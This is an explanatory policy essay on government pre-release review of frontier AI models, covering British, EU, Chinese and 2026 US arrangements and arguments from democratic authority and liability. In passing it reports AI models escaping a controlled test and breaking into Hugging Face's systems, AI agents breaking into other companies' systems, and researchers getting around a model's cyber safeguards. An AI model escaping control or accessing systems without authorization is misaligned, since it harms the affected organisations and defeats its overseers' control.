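# Should elected governments review frontier AI models before release?

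## What it means for a government to review an AI model before release

In a pre-release review, a government, or testers working for one, examines an AI model before its developer lets outsiders use it. The examiners look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and for weaknesses in the safeguards against them. The review may produce only a private report to the company, or the government may also have approval power, the legal authority to forbid the release until the company meets certain conditions. Most of the political argument is about approval power, because without it the company remains free to release the model.

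Britain tests models by agreement with their developers. The European Union has a law backed by fines, and China requires companies to pass a government assessment before they offer many AI services to the public. In the United States, the Trump administration had mostly avoided regulating AI, but by May 2026 it was reportedly considering a plan, modelled on Britain's, to vet frontier models before release (Semafor, *White House reportedly weighs vetting AI models*, 2026).

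### Frontier models and how they reach the public

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold. A law needs a firmer definition so that companies know whether it applies to them. Lawmakers base that definition on what a model can do in tests, the size of the company, or training compute, which is the number of calculations used to train the model.

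Compute is a stand-in for danger. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends its use because governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even after release, whereas a developer can count the calculations. The usual threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which already misses some capable models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) estimates that no Chinese model released by October 2026 had reached that threshold, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that compute. Yet Hogue-Spears (2026), in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, points out that one of those models, Moonshot's Kimi K3, scores near the top on coding and autonomous tasks.

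Release means giving people outside the developer access to a model, whether they pay or not. It can happen in stages. For example, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners on June 26, 2026, and to everyone else on July 9.

One way to release a model is as a hosted service, in which the model stays on computers the developer controls and users send it requests over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended both models worldwide because it had no way to check users' nationality in real time. Hogue-Spears writes that businesses that had built on the models lost them overnight.

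The alternative is to publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Anyone with enough hardware can then download the open-weight model, run it offline, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Nobody can undo the release, because deleting the developer's original file doesn't remove the copies on other people's machines, and there is no list of those copies.

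The timing of a review therefore matters much more for open weights. If testers find a danger in a hosted model a month after release, there is still something to turn off. If they find it in an open-weight model, they can warn the likely victims and help them prepare, but they can't get the model back. (Stolen weights are just as hard to recover, so hosting is only as good as the developer's security.)

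Some risks arise without any release, when a developer tests a model or uses it internally, for example to write code or run experiments. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that several of its models had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A review that started only when the company was ready to sell the models would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

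### From notice to licence

The degree of government involvement depends on who makes the decision and what happens if officials do nothing. The second factor matters because agencies run short of staff and time, and often do nothing.

The lightest arrangement is notice, in which the company tells the government that it plans to release a model and may include a summary of its own test results. The company makes all the decisions about the release, which goes ahead on the planned day even if no official reads the notice.

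In voluntary testing, a company agrees to let government experts use a model before the public does. The company chooses which version to hand over, how long the experts can test it, and what to do about their findings. It can release the model without any action from officials, and their concerns may have little effect unless the government is willing to publicize them or pressure the company in some other way.

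A legislature can make testing compulsory without having the government approve or reject the model. The company must then give access or pay a fine, but it still decides whether to release. Much depends on whether the statute makes the company wait until the testers finish. An idle agency delays nobody if the company is free to go ahead, but if the company must wait and the statute sets no deadline, a slow agency can block a model for months without ever having judged it dangerous.

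In a stronger version, officials who think a model is too dangerous to release can ask a court to halt it. The government bears the burden of proof, and the release goes ahead if it doesn't object. The weak point is speed, because the judge may have only days to weigh technical and possibly secret evidence, and an order issued after the weights are online would do very little.

When approval is required before release, a company may not release a model until an agency agrees. The company therefore has to persuade the agency, and official inaction keeps the model off the market. Belfield calls this "release gate regulation" and describes regulators who study independent test results and can demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before they approve a model. A legislature can soften the rule by making approval automatic if the agency hasn't decided within, say, 60 days.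 If the deadline is short enough, the power to approve is not very different from a right to object.

A licence to operate applies to a company rather than to a particular model. The government decides which companies may build or sell frontier models, and it can revoke that permission. In Belfield's sketch, only developers who submit to oversight may train the riskiest systems, and a developer that refuses cannot get enough advanced chips to do so. If the government fails to act under such a scheme, newcomers suffer most, because they cannot start without a licence while firms that already hold one can carry on.

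Government review can work differently in practice than it does on paper. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, although a White House official, quoted by Hogue-Spears, said that "no such permission is required or granted." ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* opens with a remark by Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, who called the American position a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime." Under de facto licensing in this sense, companies wait for government consent that no law requires. They face the delay of a formal approval system, but have no published standard to meet and no refusal they could appeal.

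### What counts as an elected government

"Elected government" here includes the legislature, the president or ministers, and the agencies that test AI models. Voters elect the legislature and choose the president or ministers either directly or through it. These politicians answer for the agencies, whose staff voters do not choose.

In November 2026, a committee of British MPs proposed one way to divide the work of review, which the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises. Ministers, who are accountable to Parliament, would decide which risks society should accept. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, would supply the technical evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the limits. This division seems right, because experts should judge how much a model would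 help an attacker but not how much of that danger the public should accept.

Voters have less direct control in the European Union. The AI Office, which supervises the developers of general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission. National governments, not voters, nominate the commissioners, and the directly elected European Parliament confirms them and can dismiss them as a body. China has no competitive national elections, so its experience is evidence about how a release gate works but not about whether voters can control one.

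The source of the power to review also matters. When a legislature creates a review by statute, it votes on which companies must take part, what they must show, how long officials may take and where a company can appeal. A new minister cannot quickly rewrite those rules. A review that runs on executive discretion, such as the American framework under Executive Order 14409, rests on an order, an agreement or a phone call from a president, a minister or an agency. It can be set up quickly and adapted easily to new technology, but officials can just as easily drop it or apply it to one company and not to its rival. The June order that took Anthropic's models offline was a mixture of the two, since it rested on legal authority over exports, which the government had mostly used to restrict the sale of AI chips.

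An agreement with AI companies does not guarantee a government access to their models, as Britain found in 2026. In September there were reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until a US review was complete, and UK AISI wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, but the institute had no legal power to make the companies hand over anything if they refused.

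### Britain, the European Union and China in late 2026

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Agreements with developers; no AI statute | AI Act, enforceable against general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 | Interim Measures issued by government agencies, in force since August 15, 2023 |
| Before release | UK AISI tests the models that developers share | Developer assesses the risks and reports to the AI Office | Provider of a covered public service completes a security assessment and files its algorithm |
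| Power to stop a model | No AI-specific power | No approval step; the Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall | Yes, for covered public services |
| If officials do nothing | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead | Service waits |

British ministers have kept the option of legislation open but have not used it. Narayan said in August that binding rules could follow if voluntary testing stopped giving adequate protection, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow If Tech Giants Fail Voluntary Safety Tests*. In October the minister promised amendments to a pending cybersecurity bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. The MPs' committee, whose recommendations do not bind the government, wants to go much further, with a regulator that can require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and prohibit deployment.

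The European system leaves the first judgment to the developer. The AI Act puts extra duties on models that may pose "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models, and companies can show that they meet those duties by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signatories assess a model's risks before putting it on the market and go ahead only if they find the risks acceptable under their own criteria. They must send the AI Office a report by the day of release. If the office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it sends an interim one without delay. The office does not have to read either report before the model is released. The Code also covers unreleased models in one respect, since a signatory's safety framework must take into account the models it is developing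 or using itself.

The Commission's main powers apply after a model is released. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, request access to the source code, and fine a company up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under *Article 93*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, it may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These are serious powers over a hosted service, but recalling an open-weight model could remove it from the developer's download page and leave every existing copy running. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, and Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got additional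 questions. Christoph doubts that the office has enough staff to do this work.

China is the only one of the three where a company must clear a government check before release. Article 17 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Research and internal tools fall outside the Measures. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that companies submit a battery of test results to the Cyberspace Administration and give officials accounts to try the model, but historically have not had to hand over the weights. Most of the work concerns political and social content, because the system grew out of internet censorship. Cyberattack tests were not part of the filing when Sheehan spoke in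 July 2026, though he expected regulators to add them.

Experts disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* contrasts Sheehan's finding that regulators came to treat registration like a licence with the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang's report that lawyers see many firms now merely registering. Both may be right about different years. Sheehan recalls companies holding models back for three to six months in 2023 and says the process has since moved closer to registration. The number of filings also suggests this. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) reports that the authorities had accepted filings for 988 services by June 30, 2026, and officials are unlikely to have examined each one closely. Companies also do not file again for every new version of a model.

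The Measures govern services offered to the public inside China, so they are a poor fit for weights that anyone abroad can download. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce proposed export licences for the core technology of leading models, including weights, and required companies to register such exports in the meantime. The draft did not settle whether posting weights online counts as an export, but the interim registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk reads as a possible reference to open release.

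## How the United States began reviewing models in 2026

Anthropic, the San Francisco firm that makes the Claude models, imposed the year's first restriction itself. On April 7, 2026, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

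Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers to reach the same level soon. The company was also discussing the model's abilities with US officials. The executive order that President Trump signed in June later included early access for chosen defenders.

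The government already had people who tested models before release. They worked at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that examines models by agreement with their developers. On May 5 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had also renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, and had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models the public had never seen. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is CAISI's parent agency.)

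Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure abilities that would be hard to measure in a version that refuses dangerous requests. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI reports its findings to the company but cannot require changes.

### The draft order that Trump withdrew

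In May the White House tried to make this testing more formal. On May 20 it invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity the following afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some of the executives were already on planes to Washington.

*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft of the order. Most of the draft concerned the government's own computer security. One section told agencies to design a voluntary process in which a developer could ask whether its model was powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it was, the developer could give the government and selected partners access before public release so that they could find and repair vulnerable software. A clause stating that the draft did not authorize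 any mandatory licensing appeared word for word in the order that Trump eventually signed.

The government would have had up to 90 days with each model. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that companies had given agencies a lot of help in earlier tests and had largely explained what the models could do, but that agencies now felt ready to examine models on their own.

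Ninety days is a long review period given how often developers release models. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who noted that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every review used its full period, testers would have about six models under review at any time. An industry source raised a different concern in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026): a company that gave the US government access to its model for 90 days might be unable to share it with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. The reports from Britain in September suggest that this concern was reasonable.

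Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, the former White House AI and crypto czar, had all lobbied Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios. Sacks reportedly told him that the industry feared a voluntary review could become mandatory licensing in practice, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of the American lead. One unnamed source said Trump "just hates regulation."

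The administration was divided. Frazier and Rozenshtein report that a faction including the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the order signed, and days earlier the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures on the populist right had asked for a mandatory test, a much stronger measure. Trump signed a revised version twelve days after withdrawing the draft.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

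The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on June 2, is only a few pages long. As in the draft, most of it is about defending government networks, hiring security specialists and coordinating the repair of software flaws. Only Section 3 covers the review of models.

That section gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up a test and a framework. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency led the work. The NSA is the intelligence agency that conducts electronic eavesdropping and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, had only a consulting role, and the order does not mention CAISI, although CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations.

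A model becomes a covered frontier model if it scores high enough on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the NSA sets the threshold after consulting other officials. Only this score counts, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not be covered, though CAISI could still examine it under its own agreements. Because the benchmark is secret, a company can't tell from public documents whether its model is covered, and has to ask. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

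Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask that question while the model is still in development. If the answer is yes, the developer can give the government access, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The order lists securing critical infrastructure as a purpose of this early access. Elsewhere, it names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help from such models.

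Under the order, the government may have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". Those partners get the model before the public does, but the order doesn't specify how long before. If a developer gives the government a model on September 1 and uses the full 30 days, partners such as banks and utilities could start work with it on October 1, and the public might get it in the middle of October or in December. Press reports often describe the 30-day period slightly inaccurately. Fortune (2026), for example, described vetting for up to a month before public release.

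Participation is optional at every stage. The agencies have no instructions about what to do if a model turns out to be dangerous. They cannot require a fix or a delay under this section, and they do not have to publish what they find.

Section 3(c) then addresses the fear that had stopped the draft. It provides that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This means that an agency can't cite section 3 as its authority for a licensing scheme. The clause is narrower than a ban on licensing, although a White House official later described it to Axios in roughly those terms. An agency keeps any power it has from other sources, and section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give to departments and their heads. Section 5 also denies companies any right to enforce the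 order in court, so a developer that believed officials had broken the terms of the framework could not sue under the order.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department relied on one of those other laws.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive work. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to export either model.

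Lutnick's letter cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, according to Karen Freifeld of Reuters, who saw a copy. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that in this type of letter, known as an "is informed" letter, the department confidentially tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. The department could act within a day because these letters involve no public rule or advance notice.

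The restriction covered every destination and foreign nationals inside the United States. Export law has long treated the release of controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. Lutnick applied the idea to people who only use a model over the internet. Anthropic needed a licence before staff at a London bank, or an Indian engineer on a work visa in its own offices, could send Fable 5 a question. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. Within two weeks, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the restriction.

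American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic could not immediately separate them from foreign users. It therefore switched off both models for everyone, as it announced the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick's letter did not discuss the events that prompted it. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic partner, had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government had learned of their report. How serious this was is still in dispute. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites administration officials who said the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic answered that it exposed only minor, previously known flaws. The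 company later reported that older and weaker models, including some from its competitors, could do the same tasks. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it named the models it tested, whereas the officials gave Fox Business neither their own names nor any technical detail.

The two sides also disagree about the phone calls on June 12. Officials say that Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns, that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat, and that the company could have avoided export controls by engaging more seriously. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that there was no retreat and that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. According to the source, the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The relationship was already bad. Earlier in the year,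 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist.

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic had given it to US government testers, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations. A person close to the company told Freifeld that the government had approved the release. If that is right, the problem arose even though officials had examined the model and been satisfied with it. Within three days of the release, Amazon's researchers found something that changed the officials' minds.

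The decision to act was also quick and involved few people. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the controls and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### How access returned

Anthropic's engineers and government officials met almost daily after the shutdown. On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from firms such as Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

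The Commerce Department first eased the controls on June 26, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it had made "significant progress" and no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Fable 5 remained under the controls. For a few days, selected organisations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while the public could not use the safer Fable 5. This would make sense if officials cared more about who was using a model than about its safeguards.

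On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and on July 1 Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users around the world, nineteen days after switching it off. The company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches requests and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier stopped the technique in the Amazon report in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

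Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand during the tests. It promised to tell officials quickly about serious ways around its safeguards and to set aside computing power for government testing. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the end of the licence requirement as following from these commitments. They resemble the commitments that Executive Order 14409 asks developers to make voluntarily, but Anthropic made them while its best-known product was offline.

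Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Secretary Lutnick wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6. The national cyber director's office and the White House's science and technology office asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI had begun showing the White House what the model could do before the Anthropic order. On June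 24, its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI agreed and opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on June 26, the same day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for selected users. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access customer by customer.

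In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI said it had shared the participants' names with officials but did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and cyber defenders. OpenAI had gone along because it thought this was the best way to reach a wide release within weeks, while the administration was still working out the framework under the executive order. OpenAI did not rate the model in its most dangerous category. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working attack by itself.

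CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Late on July 7, the company announced that GPT-5.6 would be generally available two days later. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official disputed this, saying decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies."

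That is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's post a week earlier about approving Fable 5. Legally, the official had a point, since no law stopped OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, and the company described the arrangement as a request. But the request came less than two weeks after the same administration had sent a letter forcing the newest models of OpenAI's main rival off the market, so OpenAI's managers had reason to fear similar treatment if they refused. As a result of the request, the general public waited thirteen days for GPT-5.6, compared with nineteen for the return of Fable 5.

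The rollout also followed the sequence in section 3 of the executive order quite closely, with the government first, chosen partners next and everyone else last. The framework meant to govern that sequence did not exist yet.

### A framework nobody outside has read

The agencies finished the framework by their August 1 deadline, and the White House arranged to brief companies on August 4. An official confirmed this to CBS News but would not describe the framework's contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). On the day of the briefing, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Semafor expected the framework to follow the evaluations already under way.

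The White House did not publish the framework, and on September 10, more than a month later, CBS News reported that it was still not public. The big developers could learn the terms in a meeting. A smaller company that was not invited had to decide whether to volunteer for a process it had not read. Volunteering was how it would find out whether its model passed the threshold, which it was not allowed to know. Voters and most outside experts could do little more than read the executive order and watch what happened to particular models.

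### The September accord

By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into other companies' systems. Trump responded with a one-page agreement, which he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on September 29. Microsoft, which had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, did not sign this one.

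The White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits each company to four layers of control, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. The controls are meant to cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to prevent models from accessing computer systems without authorization. An internal team checks that the controls work, and then an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the process and makes sure that problems are fixed.

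The accord covers some dangers that the executive order leaves out. It applies during training, so it could in principle catch a model that escapes from a test before anyone has considered selling it. It also covers more than a benchmark of hacking skill does. But the government has no part in the checks. The signatories did not promise to show officials a model before release, and they choose and pay their own auditors.

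Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It has no legal force, though the signatories allowed that it might make sense over time to turn the steps into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but he did not name any potential members (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls*).

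Early in November, Reuters quoted Trump as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation." The two statements can be reconciled if Trump accepts guardrails that companies adopt but objects to guardrails imposed by law. That interpretation fits the accord and the executive order better than it fits the June 12 letter.

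On December 3, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories to agree on dates, which CNA lists, citing a White House statement. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how it will implement its internal controls. The companies committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. None of the listed milestones involves giving the government a model to test.

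## The case that elected governments, not companies, should decide

The September accord left the companies in charge of their own releases. People who want the government to make the final decision usually argue either that a company has no right to risk strangers' safety or that courts would act too late, because they act only after a disaster. A person could accept one argument without the other, and the two support slightly different laws.

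### Who may impose a risk on strangers

The argument about authority runs as follows:

1. The release of a frontier model can expose people to a serious risk that they have not agreed to bear.
2. A decision to expose people to such a risk should belong to an institution that those people can hold to account.
3. People can vote a government out of office, but they cannot remove a company's board.
4. So an elected government should have the last word on whether a company may release such a model.

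Some releases clearly create risk for people who never agreed to it. A business that pays for a model accepts the terms of service and can stop paying, but if a hacker uses the same model to steal a hospital's records, the patients had no such choice and may never have heard of the developer. Many other releases, such as a cheaper version of an older model, add little danger to what is already available, and the argument about consent doesn't apply to them. It therefore supports review of models with dangerous abilities, but not of AI in general.

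Not every risk that people impose on others needs a public vote. Drivers, for example, put pedestrians at some risk without asking them. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), by the Swedish philosopher of risk Sven Ove Hansson, argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right gives way when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Driving more or less meets this test, because pedestrians also benefit from cars and ambulances, and because legislatures set speed limits and license drivers. Frontier AI might meet it too, since so many people use it. But somebody has to decide which rules make the system fair, and the company that profits from a release is a poor choice for that job.

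Some philosophers doubt that AI companies need democratic authority. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022) that calls for wider public participation in AI are poorly justified because they answer no real demand for legitimacy. In his view, a state must justify itself to citizens because it forces them to obey, while a company that puts a product on the market doesn't force anyone.

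Others think private power needs the same kind of justification. In *Private Government* (2017), Elizabeth Anderson argues that employers govern their workers by giving orders and punishing disobedience, and that the workers mostly have no say in it. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) argues more broadly that a person is unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that power is never used. Jamie Susskind applies this tradition to technology firms in *The Digital Republic* (2022).

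Neither idea fits a model release perfectly. A developer does not give orders to hospital patients, and it does not interfere with them itself but only helps the hacker who does. The argument about authority is probably stronger without the claim that AI companies are a kind of government. It only needs the claim that they put outsiders at risk, and legislatures already regulate such risks from airlines and chemical plants.

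AI companies often understand their own models best, but expertise alone does not give them the right to decide for the public. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to infer that someone who knows better therefore has a right to rule. Seth Lazar, a philosopher of AI, distinguishes in *Power and AI* (2022) between what power is used for, how it is used and who holds it. A developer with good scientists and careful procedures may do well on the first two counts and still be the wrong body to decide how much danger the public should accept.

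The premise about elections is the weakest, at least in the United States in 2026. Trump is in his second term and cannot run again. Voters did not elect the commerce secretary, who took Anthropic's models off the market in June, or the director of the NSA, who sets the secret threshold for a covered frontier model. They did punish the president's party in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But the defeated Republican majority in Congress had not made any of the year's decisions about particular models. Accountability is a much better reason to give governments this power through a statute, which legislators must vote on and defend, than through letters and phone calls from the executive branch.

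*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) proposes an alternative to both companies and governments. It would give the final say over what an AI system does inside an organisation to the organisation that authorises the action and answers for the result. A bank knows its contracts and regulators better than a model developer does, so it makes sense for the bank to decide whether an AI agent may move a customer's money. But this doesn't protect people outside the bank from a stranger who might attack them with the same model. Wang more or less accepts this, and keeps a strong role for control at the source when a model has dangerous new abilities.

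*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) focuses less on elections than on whether anyone outside the company can stop a mistake. The authors note that developers build and decide, independent evaluators can inspect and warn but not stop a system, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. They want a supervisor with authority to halt a system, but they would start by having each company publish the name of the person who can say no, which it could do next week. Contracts and laws would follow. The supervisor need not be an elected official, and the argument about authority doesn't require one either, as long as elected politicians create the post, set its limits and can replace whoever holds it.

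### Why lawsuits may come too late

The argument about prevention does not depend on any view of legitimacy:

1. A company takes enough care only if it expects to bear the cost of the harm it might cause.
2. Courts cannot make it bear that cost if the harm is greater than the company can pay or if victims cannot trace the harm to the company, and no payment can undo some harms.
3. A frontier model could cause harm of this sort.
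4. So the law should require precautions before release, and not rely only on compensation afterwards.

Most of this argument comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, who compared two ways of controlling risk in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Under liability, injured people sue after the event, and the prospect of paying damages makes companies careful. Under regulation, a public authority sets requirements before anyone gets hurt. Shavell thought the choice depended on four factors. Two favour liability, because companies usually know more than officials about their own risks, and courts have to work only when something goes wrong, while regulators have to check everyone. The other two favour regulation, because a company may be unable to pay for the harm it does, and it may escape a lawsuit altogether.

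Suppose a developer is worth $50 billion, and its new model could cause $500 billion of damage, perhaps by helping someone shut down a large part of the power grid. More testing and better safeguards would cost $2 billion and cut the chance of this disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. That reduction is worth $5 billion to society but only $500 million to the company, because the company can lose no more than the $50 billion it has. If its managers care only about money, they will skip the extra tests and safeguards.

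In general, a precaution is worth taking when it costs less than Δp × H, where Δp is the reduction in the probability of disaster and H is the harm. A company facing only liability will take it when it costs less than q × Δp × W, where q is the chance that victims trace the harm to the company and win, and W is the harm or the most the company can pay, whichever is smaller. In the example, the company would refuse every precaution costing between $500 million and $5 billion, though society would gain from all of them. If victims had only an even chance of proving their case, the lower figure would fall to $250 million. Larger damages would not help, because the company could not pay them.

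Harm involving AI can be hard to trace to a particular model. An attacker may use several models, including an open-weight model that someone else has retrained, and leave no record of which one supplied the crucial step. The victim of a break-in often doesn't know who did it, let alone which software the attacker used. In these cases the chance that a company is held liable could be very small, so even a rich company would have little reason to fear a lawsuit.

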